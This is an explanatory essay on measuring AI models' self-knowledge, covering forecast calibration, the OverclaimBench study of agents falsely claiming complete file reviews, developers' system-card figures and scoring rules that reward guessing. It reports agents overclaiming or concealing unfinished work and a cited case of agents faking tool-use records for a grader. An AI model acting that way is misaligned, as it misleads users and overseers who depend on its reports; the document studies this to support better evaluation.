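Employers who ask applicants to rate their own skills assume that people know roughly how able they are. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) pooled 41 studies that compared people's estimates of their own cognitive ability with their scores on ability tests. The overall correlation was 0.33, which means that in a random pair of people, the one with the higher self-rating also gets the higher test score about 61% of the time. Test scores themselves predict job performance only modestly, so an employer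 may learn even less from self-ratings than this figure suggests.

Self-estimates were more accurate when people compared themselves with a clearly specified group, and when they rated numerical ability instead of general ability. "How good are you at arithmetic compared with other first-year students?" should therefore get a more informative answer than "How intelligent are you?" But a narrow question doesn't always help, since estimates were less accurate for abilities people think about less often, such as reasoning speed.

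The correlation does not show whether people rate themselves too highly overall, since inflating every rating by the same amount would leave it unchanged. Freund and Kasten cite a 1999 study by Kruger and Dunning, who tested people on humour, logical reasoning and grammar. The bottom quarter overestimated their performance the most, while the top performers slightly underestimated theirs. Some of this may be a statistical artefact, because the lowest scorers on a noisy test include some people who were unlucky. Correcting for the noise shrinks the asymmetry but does not remove it. If applicants behave the same way, an employer who relies on self-ratings will overrate the weakest applicants the most.

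### How to score a forecast

Researchers can ask a model to estimate its probability of success on each of many tasks, then have it attempt them. Comparing the estimates with the results shows how much the model overestimates its success overall and, separately, whether it gives higher estimates for tasks it can do than for tasks it can't.

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the success rate. A model that forecasts an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and completes 27 of them (54%) is overconfident by 26 percentage points.

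The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting a completed task as 1 and a failed one as 0. Lower is better. Each completed task contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failed task contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the model's score is (27 × 0.04 + 23 × 0.64)/50 = 0.316. A constant forecast of 54% would have scored 0.248. The difference is the square of the model's overconfidence, (0.80 − 0.54)² = 0.26². A useful benchmark is 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%, which requires no knowledge of the model.

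If a model forecasts 80% for every task, its forecasts don't show which tasks it will fail. If it had instead forecast 90% for the 27 tasks it completed and 70% for the 23 it failed, it would still be overconfident by about 27 points, but anyone who noticed the pattern could identify every failure. Researchers measure how well forecasts separate completed tasks from failed ones with the AUROC, the chance that a random completed task got a higher forecast than a random failed one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, for the first set of forecasts and 1 for the second.

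### Forecasts made before a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models improved with each step up in general ability. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning because a model that reasons first may solve the whole task before forecasting whether it can.

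*Blind Spots* (2026) compared the large GLM-5.2 with two much smaller models on tasks done in a computer terminal. Each model saw only the task description and gave five forecasts of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, all three models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates, so their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points. GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier benchmark. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 an evaluator would get by assuming a 50% chance of success every time.

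Larger models can do just as badly when the work is hard. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. The models worked as agents, able to use tools such as file search and an editor over many steps. Before each attempt, a separate agent running the same model read the task and the existing code and estimated the chance of success. After the attempt, another agent running the same model reviewed the proposed change and estimated the chance that it was correct.

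| Model | Tasks completed | Overconfidence before | AUROC before | Overconfidence after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 points | 0.62 | 39 points | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 points | 0.53 | 55 points | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 points | 0.64 | 34 points | 0.55 |

Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Brier scores for forecasts made before the task ranged from 0.33 to 0.77, all worse than a constant forecast of 50% would score. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are imprecise, and even the best are compatible with chance. But Barkan and colleagues' results, from a much larger set of tasks, make it likely that most models have some weak ability to tell what they can do. The models' forecasts are therefore more useful for ranking tasks by difficulty than as probabilities.

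An evaluator who has a sample of results can correct the overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's post-task estimates to fit the known outcomes, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 points to 1. But the rescaled estimates were no better at identifying failures, and an evaluator with enough results to rescale them already knows the model's success rate.

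Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row, earning a dollar for each accepted task it completed and losing a dollar for each one it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them, and they showed it the results of its earlier attempts. At the end, all the models still forecast success more than half the time. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more as they went along, mainly because they turned down more work and only slightly because they chose better.

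The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts. The models acted on these forecasts and lost money when the forecasts were too high, which suggests that the forecasts were more than an attempt to impress. An overconfident agent will therefore tend to accept jobs that it should pass to someone else.

Barkan and colleagues did not compare models with people on their tasks. They cite research by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models were usually about as good as people, or better, at telling which answers they would get right. So models' poor self-knowledge may not be unusual by human standards.

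### Does doing the task help?

The table contains little evidence that models judge their success better once they have done the work. All three models had a slightly lower AUROC after the task than before, although none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the agent that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success because a technical detail would be hard to get right. The reviewer saw a tidy solution and gave 82%, but the solution failed.

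Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence to 26 points for GPT, 40 for Gemini and 20 for Claude. For one small change to a library catalogue, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer looking for bugs correctly noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave 25%. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so it didn't make the model better at distinguishing them.

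The evidence about estimates made during the work is mixed. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell as GPT and Claude agents progressed, by similar amounts whether the attempt later succeeded or failed. Barkan and colleagues used a different set of software tasks and asked the working model itself for an estimate after every step. They found that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The models, the tasks and the agent giving the estimate all differed between the studies, so it's hard to say why the results differed. An evaluator could not safely use a change in confidence to predict the outcome in either study.

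### OverclaimBench

A statement such as "I read all 240 files" is a factual claim about the model's own conduct, whereas an estimate that a solution is 82% likely to work is an opinion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that checks such factual claims. A final response counts as overclaiming if it reports work that the agent's own record shows the agent did not do, regardless of the agent's intentions or the quality of its work.

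The test has five scenarios, each of which asks for a short report on a large collection of files:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 documents)

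The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each collection. For example, the infrastructure files contained a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off, and the planning documents described a backup job that reported success while failing. The researchers asked agents to say how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to lie. Every collection fitted within every proprietary model's memory for a single session, so agents using those models did not have to skip files for lack of space.

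Checking a claim takes two steps. First, a program searches the record of everything the agent's tools returned. The agent gets credit for opening a file if the record contains at least one line found only in that file, even if a helper agent opened it. Then a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the agent's final response alongside the list of opened and unopened files. If the agent missed any files, the model decides whether the response admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

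Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini refused the three scenarios involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The percentages below are rounded.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: did not mention it | Incomplete: claimed full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
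| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
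| All runs | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. Grok made few explicit false claims, but it usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues therefore count both false claims and omissions as misleading, and by that measure about 80% of incomplete reviews misled the reader. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, at 59%, and GPT-5.6-luna the highest, at 96%.

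The standard for counting a file as opened was lenient. Agents read every line in only 19% of runs, and some that opened every file read less than half of the text.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers at least knew that someone should look again. These figures pool scenarios of different difficulty, which may explain some of the differences. Still, agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 2% of the time otherwise.

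In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required agents to share the work with helper agents or forbade it. Sharing cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the proportion of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, so a customer would have even less reason to expect a warning when a review was incomplete. Overall, misleading reports still fell from 46% of runs without helpers to about 31% of runs with them.

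Smyth and colleagues caution that they used only five scenarios. They developed these scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They made the collections large and scattered the evidence for each defect, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. Some models may have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested.

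They suspect this happens because training rewards reports that look complete and may even lower a model's score for admitting a gap, but they did not test this. OpenAI has blamed a similar problem in its older o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and says it reduced the problem by rewarding models for admitting failure. But the GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

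### Developers' own figures

AI companies now report their models' false claims of having completed tasks in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes an automated classifier that flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. In training environments that several models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated investigations, in which Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models.

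These rates are not directly comparable with those from OverclaimBench. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its OverclaimBench runs, while Anthropic flagged 0.20% of the model's training episodes. Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and training includes many tasks that a model can simply finish, whereas OverclaimBench consists of tedious jobs on which a model is more likely to stop early. A model could have a very low rate overall and a high one on tedious work, so a buyer needs the rate for tasks like their own.

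OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports, such as false claims to have completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer Astra. Another test gave the models a task that would normally need a web search, but no working search tool. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, and says it does not expect the coding test's rates to match those in real use. Sol is a weak baseline for judging Astra's seemingly large improvement, since Sol disclosed only 5% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

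### Why a record makes a claim stronger evidence

A claim is good evidence only if a model is much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. In OverclaimBench, agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 others. Even if agents claimed a complete review in all 366 of those runs, only 47% of such claims would have been true. Agents opened every file in 32% of runs overall, so hearing the claim could raise an evaluator's estimate that an agent had done so from 32% to at most 47%. The evaluator could find out whether the agent opened every file by checking the record of the run.

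A record of what a model did can't prove or disprove a general claim such as "I am a careful reviewer", because the claim doesn't refer to any particular action, and a careless model can make it just as easily. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable predictors of how well they did. Performance also varied greatly between tasks that used the same data, and general expertise in the subject did not explain the differences. So even a true claim to be good with financial data would be weak evidence of how well a model would do on a particular financial task.

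A forecast falls in between. A single forecast of 80% proves little whether the model succeeds or fails, but an evaluator can score a hundred forecasts on specific tasks against the results.

The record of what a model did has to come from a source the model can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It examined an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Some of the agents expected a grader to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool use.

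Even a genuine record shows only what the agent did with its tools. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to check, in some runs it approved the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line. The model had the whole file in its context, so the record could not disprove this claim. But in its reports, the model restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the correction. The researchers could tell that it had not checked the proof properly only because they had planted the error.

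## Scoring rules that reward guessing

An agent's log can show that it falsely claimed to have read a file, but when a model answers a factual question from memory, no log shows whether it knew the answer or guessed. The evaluator has to infer this from results over many questions, and the most common scoring rule makes this harder because it rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Binary scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always scores higher on average than abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. They give the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so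 guessing one scores higher on average than answering "I don't know".

A model can learn to guess without any information about the scoring rule. Developers compare versions of a model by their scores and keep the higher-scoring ones, so over time they select for guessing.

Rewarding guesses can badly distort a comparison between models. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its lead came from its readiness to guess. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and came out slightly ahead, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

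Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of models' plausible wrong answers to the first stage of training rather than to the scoring rule. In that stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The paper compares writing valid statements with the easier job of telling valid statements from errors. If a model's probabilities would classify statements badly, the model must also produce errors. Its error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus some correction terms that are usually small. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can get birthdays wrong because no pattern predicts them.

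For arbitrary facts of this kind, the error rate after the first stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training can teach the model to abstain instead, but developers have little reason to do that if abstaining lowers the score.

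### Deductions in human examinations

Examiners have long dealt with guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question with k options, the usual deduction is 1/(k − 1) of a mark. With five options, a blind guess gains a full mark one time in five and loses a quarter of a mark four times in five, which averages out to zero.

That deduction makes blind guessing pointless, but educated guessing still raises a student's expected score. A student who can rule out three of the five options has an even chance of being right, so answering is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 marks on average. Suppose two students know the same things and can each narrow 40 questions down to two options. If one answers all 40 and the other leaves them blank, the first finishes 15 marks ahead on average, so the exam partly measures willingness to guess.

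Scoring rules affect guessing in real exams. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, studied Chile's national university entrance exam, which had stopped deducting marks for wrong answers. Women had been skipping more questions than men. Removing the penalty reduced that gap and also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high-performing candidates. The SAT, the American admissions test, dropped its quarter-mark deduction for wrong answers in 2016.

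If wrong answers lose no marks, every sensible candidate answers every question. If they all do, willingness to guess no longer gives anyone an advantage, but guessing adds some luck to the scores. Blind guesses on 40 five-option questions earn 8 marks on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5.

An exam board that only wants to rank students by knowledge may accept that drawback, because it regards willingness to guess as a nuisance. For an AI model, willingness to guess is part of the criterion. A model that answers questions about drug doses will do the job worse if it guesses, so an evaluator needs to measure its guessing as well as its knowledge.

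### What a penalty does to a ranking

If a wrong answer loses L points, while a right answer still earns one and an abstention zero, then answering with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), so answering is worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

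In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A answers everything and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. Model B gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Penalty for an error | Chance of being right needed to answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 55 | 50 |
| 1 | above 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | above 75% | −80 | 20 |
| 9 | above 90% | −350 | −40 |

A is more accurate than B, but it scores lower once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a seventh of a point, because it has 5 more right answers and 35 more wrong ones. With a penalty of 9 points, even B would have scored higher by leaving every question unanswered, because only 83% of its answers were right.

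### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score abstention. They chose tests from two leaderboards that combine existing benchmarks, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added the software benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, a model that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

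The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that don't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with some factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly made-up answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy, but this doesn't solve the problem. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model could answer every question wrongly, give each answer 0% confidence, and have no calibration error. It would also get a perfect Brier score. A user who ignored the confidence figures would still get only wrong answers.

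The survey covers only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence, as they stood in mid-2025. Other tests do reward abstention, such as a bias test in HELM's wider collection on which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. But Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests can do little while the main benchmarks reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored instead of adding new tests on hallucination.

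### Open rubrics

Researchers have often penalised errors when scoring models, but usually without stating the penalty in the prompt. A model can't adapt to an unstated penalty, and an evaluator can't fairly call it overconfident for guessing under one. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will count.

The rubric can describe the stakes either as a 3-point penalty for errors or as partial credit for abstaining, worth 75% of the credit for a right answer. In both versions, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The team mainly used the second version because they thought it was easier to understand, and a small check suggested that models do about equally well with either.

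Their experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It tested whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model writes two independent answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

The next table shows the results, as percentages of all questions, when the questions included no information about scoring. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions were calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

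| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Abstained with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cared about ranking on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out.

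The researchers then added open rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0 the instructions ruled out abstaining, so the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty 1, scoring not stated | Penalty 1, told | Penalty 1, told, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
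| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 71 | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 50 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 46 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

With an open rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, though only slightly when the penalty was 0, so a developer would now have a reason to use it.

The rubric was useful even without the safeguard. Claude's accuracy rose by 9 points when it was told that abstaining earned nothing, which cut its deficit to GPT-5 from 12 points to 4. Most of that deficit had come from caution, like that of the students who left questions blank. At a penalty of 1, stating the penalty raised all four models' scores, and Grok's rose from 2 to 22. This suggests the models could hold back from guessing to some extent when told that wrong answers would lose points.

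The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. This matches the overconfidence in models' forecasts of their own success, and here the models had to act on their confidence instead of reporting it as a number.

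Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration, not a controlled comparison of the four models, which they ran on default settings. They picked the safeguard for its simplicity, and it needs three calls to the model for each question. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the argument about incentives will probably remain relevant longer than the scores.

### How often current models guess

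In mid-2025 the evidence on abstention was discouraging. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a careful respondent should often decline, for instance because they lack essential information or rest on a false premise. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't fix the models' poor reasoning about what they did not know.

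Some reasoning models have since become much more restrained. The best current evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) originally drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 subjects. The firm later removed those that had become too easy, leaving 3,000 in the current version.

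The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%, although only one in seven of its answers is wrong. The rate estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, though some of the errors may be false beliefs and not guesses. It also excludes lucky guesses, because they count as correct.

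By this measure, leading models in autumn 2026 differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. At the high end, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra still had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can know a great deal and still guess often. A low rate doesn't require knowledge either, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

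Real models, like the invented models A and B, can rank differently when a score rewards restraint as well as accuracy. In early November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of around 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Its hallucination rate was 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable leads by about 9 points with no penalty for errors and trails by 8 with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, Carbon would still score about 45, and Fable would score close to zero.

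When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the lowest hallucination rate was 28%, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google's rate has since fallen from 88%, for Gemini 3 Pro, to 4%. OpenAI's models have improved too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. All of these figures except Google's 4% come from an older set of questions, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra. But the change of questions is unlikely to explain a drop as large as Google's.

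It seems, then, that step-by-step reasoning doesn't have to make a model guess, and that much depends on how its developer trains it. The AA-Omniscience results don't show whether current models would do well on AbstentionBench, because many AbstentionBench questions have no answer, whereas the AA-Omniscience questions have answers that a model may or may not know.

Incentives have also changed a little. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's headline index, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. If a model has answered 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly and abstained on the other 1,200, one further guess adds 0.0033 points to its index if right and subtracts 0.0042 if wrong. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if it is more than about 56% likely to be right. For these questions,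 the index works roughly like a rule that gives one point for a correct answer and deducts slightly more than one for a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher place in the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Most of the index still consists of tests that give no credit for admitting failure.

### Choosing and stating the penalty

An open rubric shows whether a model can abstain when it is told the penalty for a wrong answer. Users rarely state one, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. Instructions can change a model's behavior substantially. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of questions when the scoring was unstated and on 1.5% when told to guess. Psychologists make a similar distinction between people's typical and maximum performance.

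An evaluator can ask the same questions with no rubric and with a stated penalty for wrong answers. If a model guesses freely without the rubric but abstains sensibly under the penalty, it can partly distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, and a clear instruction from whoever deploys it may be enough to limit guessing. If it guesses in both conditions, it needs a safeguard such as the consistency check, or someone to verify its answers. Developers may also train models to recognise the wording of rubrics, which would make good results under a rubric even weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

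The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how the model will be used. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. The direction of an error can also matter, since a limit that is too low is merely inconvenient. However, a heavy penalty favours models that withhold answers they would probably have got right. Someone brainstorming names for a medieval village would do better with a model that guesses.

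The scoring also recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. "It was probably 1912, but check" counts the same as "1912", though a reader would treat the two differently. The scoring works best for short questions with a single answer. A long report may contain fifty claims, some true, some false and some too vague to mark, so no single chance of being right applies to the whole report.

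Evaluators can avoid part of the argument about penalties by publishing how many questions a model got right, got wrong and declined. A hospital and a games studio could then each apply their own penalty to the same results, and might reasonably choose different models.

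## Questions about things that do not exist

When a model correctly answers a question about something real, the evaluator can't always tell knowledge from a lucky guess. If the question is about something that doesn't exist, nobody can know the answer, so any confident answer is a mistake.

Hiring psychologists were using this idea by 1984, when Anderson, Warner and Spencer asked job applicants to rate their experience with a list of tasks, some of them invented. Anyone who claimed experience with an invented task had overstated their experience, whether through dishonesty or careless reading. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) reviews this research and reports that those applicants also did worse on tests of actual performance. Pannone found the same in 1984, and Levashina, Morgeson and Campion found in 2009 that people who claimed invented items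 had less job knowledge and verbal ability.

### The overclaiming questionnaire

Psychologists call an invented item a foil when they place it among real ones to catch overclaiming. Early researchers mostly counted only the foils a person claimed to know. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, also used the answers about real items, so that one questionnaire could measure both knowledge and exaggeration.

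Their questionnaire lists 150 names, events, ideas and products in ten categories, such as fine arts and life sciences. Each category has 12 real items and three made-up ones, called foils, that sound as if they belong. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well). Any rating above 0 for a foil is an overclaim.

The hit rate, H, is the share of real items that a person claims to know, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for foils. The team used signal detection theory to turn these rates into measures of knowledge and exaggeration. The theory assumes that each item produces some feeling of familiarity and that people claim to know an item when that feeling exceeds their personal threshold.

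Suppose that familiarity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for foils and on d′ for real items, and that the threshold is t. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations above the mean that corresponds to a proportion p, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t, which gives two measures:

- accuracy: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- claiming bias: ½[z(H) + z(F)] = d′/2 − t

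Accuracy measures how well a person tells real items from foils. Claiming bias measures how far their threshold lies below the midpoint between the two curves. This bias is positive for people who claim knowledge readily and negative for cautious people.

Here are two invented models that have answered a list of 80 real items and 20 foils.

| Model | Real items claimed | Foils claimed | H | F | Accuracy | Claiming bias |
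|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 56 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | −0.56 |

B knows more than A, even though A claims to know 80 things and B only 57. Counting claims would therefore rank them in the wrong order. If A raised its threshold until it claimed only one foil in 20, as B does, it would claim about 46% of the real items, compared with B's 70%.

In a pilot study with 44 students, accuracy correlated 0.48 with scores on an intelligence test, and claiming bias correlated 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Both measures were fairly stable over eight weeks. The same people tended to overclaim in every category, even when Paulhus and colleagues reversed the rating scale for one category. So the bias was more than the habit of choosing high numbers that distorts many models' personality scores. In later experiments, the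 measure still worked when the researchers warned people about the foils or told them to make a good impression.

### When foils reveal faking

Exaggerating in a psychology study differs from faking a job application, and findings conflict on whether foils can detect faking. Bing and colleagues (2011) gave people a questionnaire on academic subjects as part of a pretend university application and found that those who overclaimed also faked more. In a similar experiment with a pretend retail job, Feeney and Goffin (2015) found that overclaiming was only very weakly related to inflated personality scores and almost unrelated to people's own admissions of faking. Ludeke and Makransky (2016) and Müller and Moshagen (2018) also found little evidence of a link.

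Dunlop and colleagues suggested that the conflict arose because claiming academic knowledge may help someone get into a university but probably won't help them get a job in a shop. Following expectancy theory, they predicted that foils would reveal faking when people want the job and the foils concern knowledge that the job seems to require. They tested this in three studies.

The first study involved 519 real applicants for firefighting jobs in Western Australia. The questionnaire mixed real items, such as the anemometer and the biscuit joiner, with invented ones, such as the "square-sided drill" and the "Jackson pulley". Claiming bias correlated at 0.24 with a social desirability scale and at 0.23 with how often applicants chose the most flattering answer on a personality test. Among the 134 applicants who reached an interview, it also correlated at 0.21 with interviewers' ratings of how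 much they promoted themselves or flattered the panel. Applicants who overclaimed also rated themselves slightly higher on honesty and humility.

These correlations are small, and the first two are partly due to claims about real items. The claiming bias formula includes the hit rate, so a knowledgeable person can look like an exaggerator. If two people each claim 10% of the foils, but one knows 90% of the real items and the other 50%, their bias scores are 0 and −0.64. For the firefighting applicants' answers to foils alone, the correlation with the social desirability scale falls to 0.18 and that with flattering answers to 0.11. An evaluator should therefore look at the false-alarm rate as well as the bias score.

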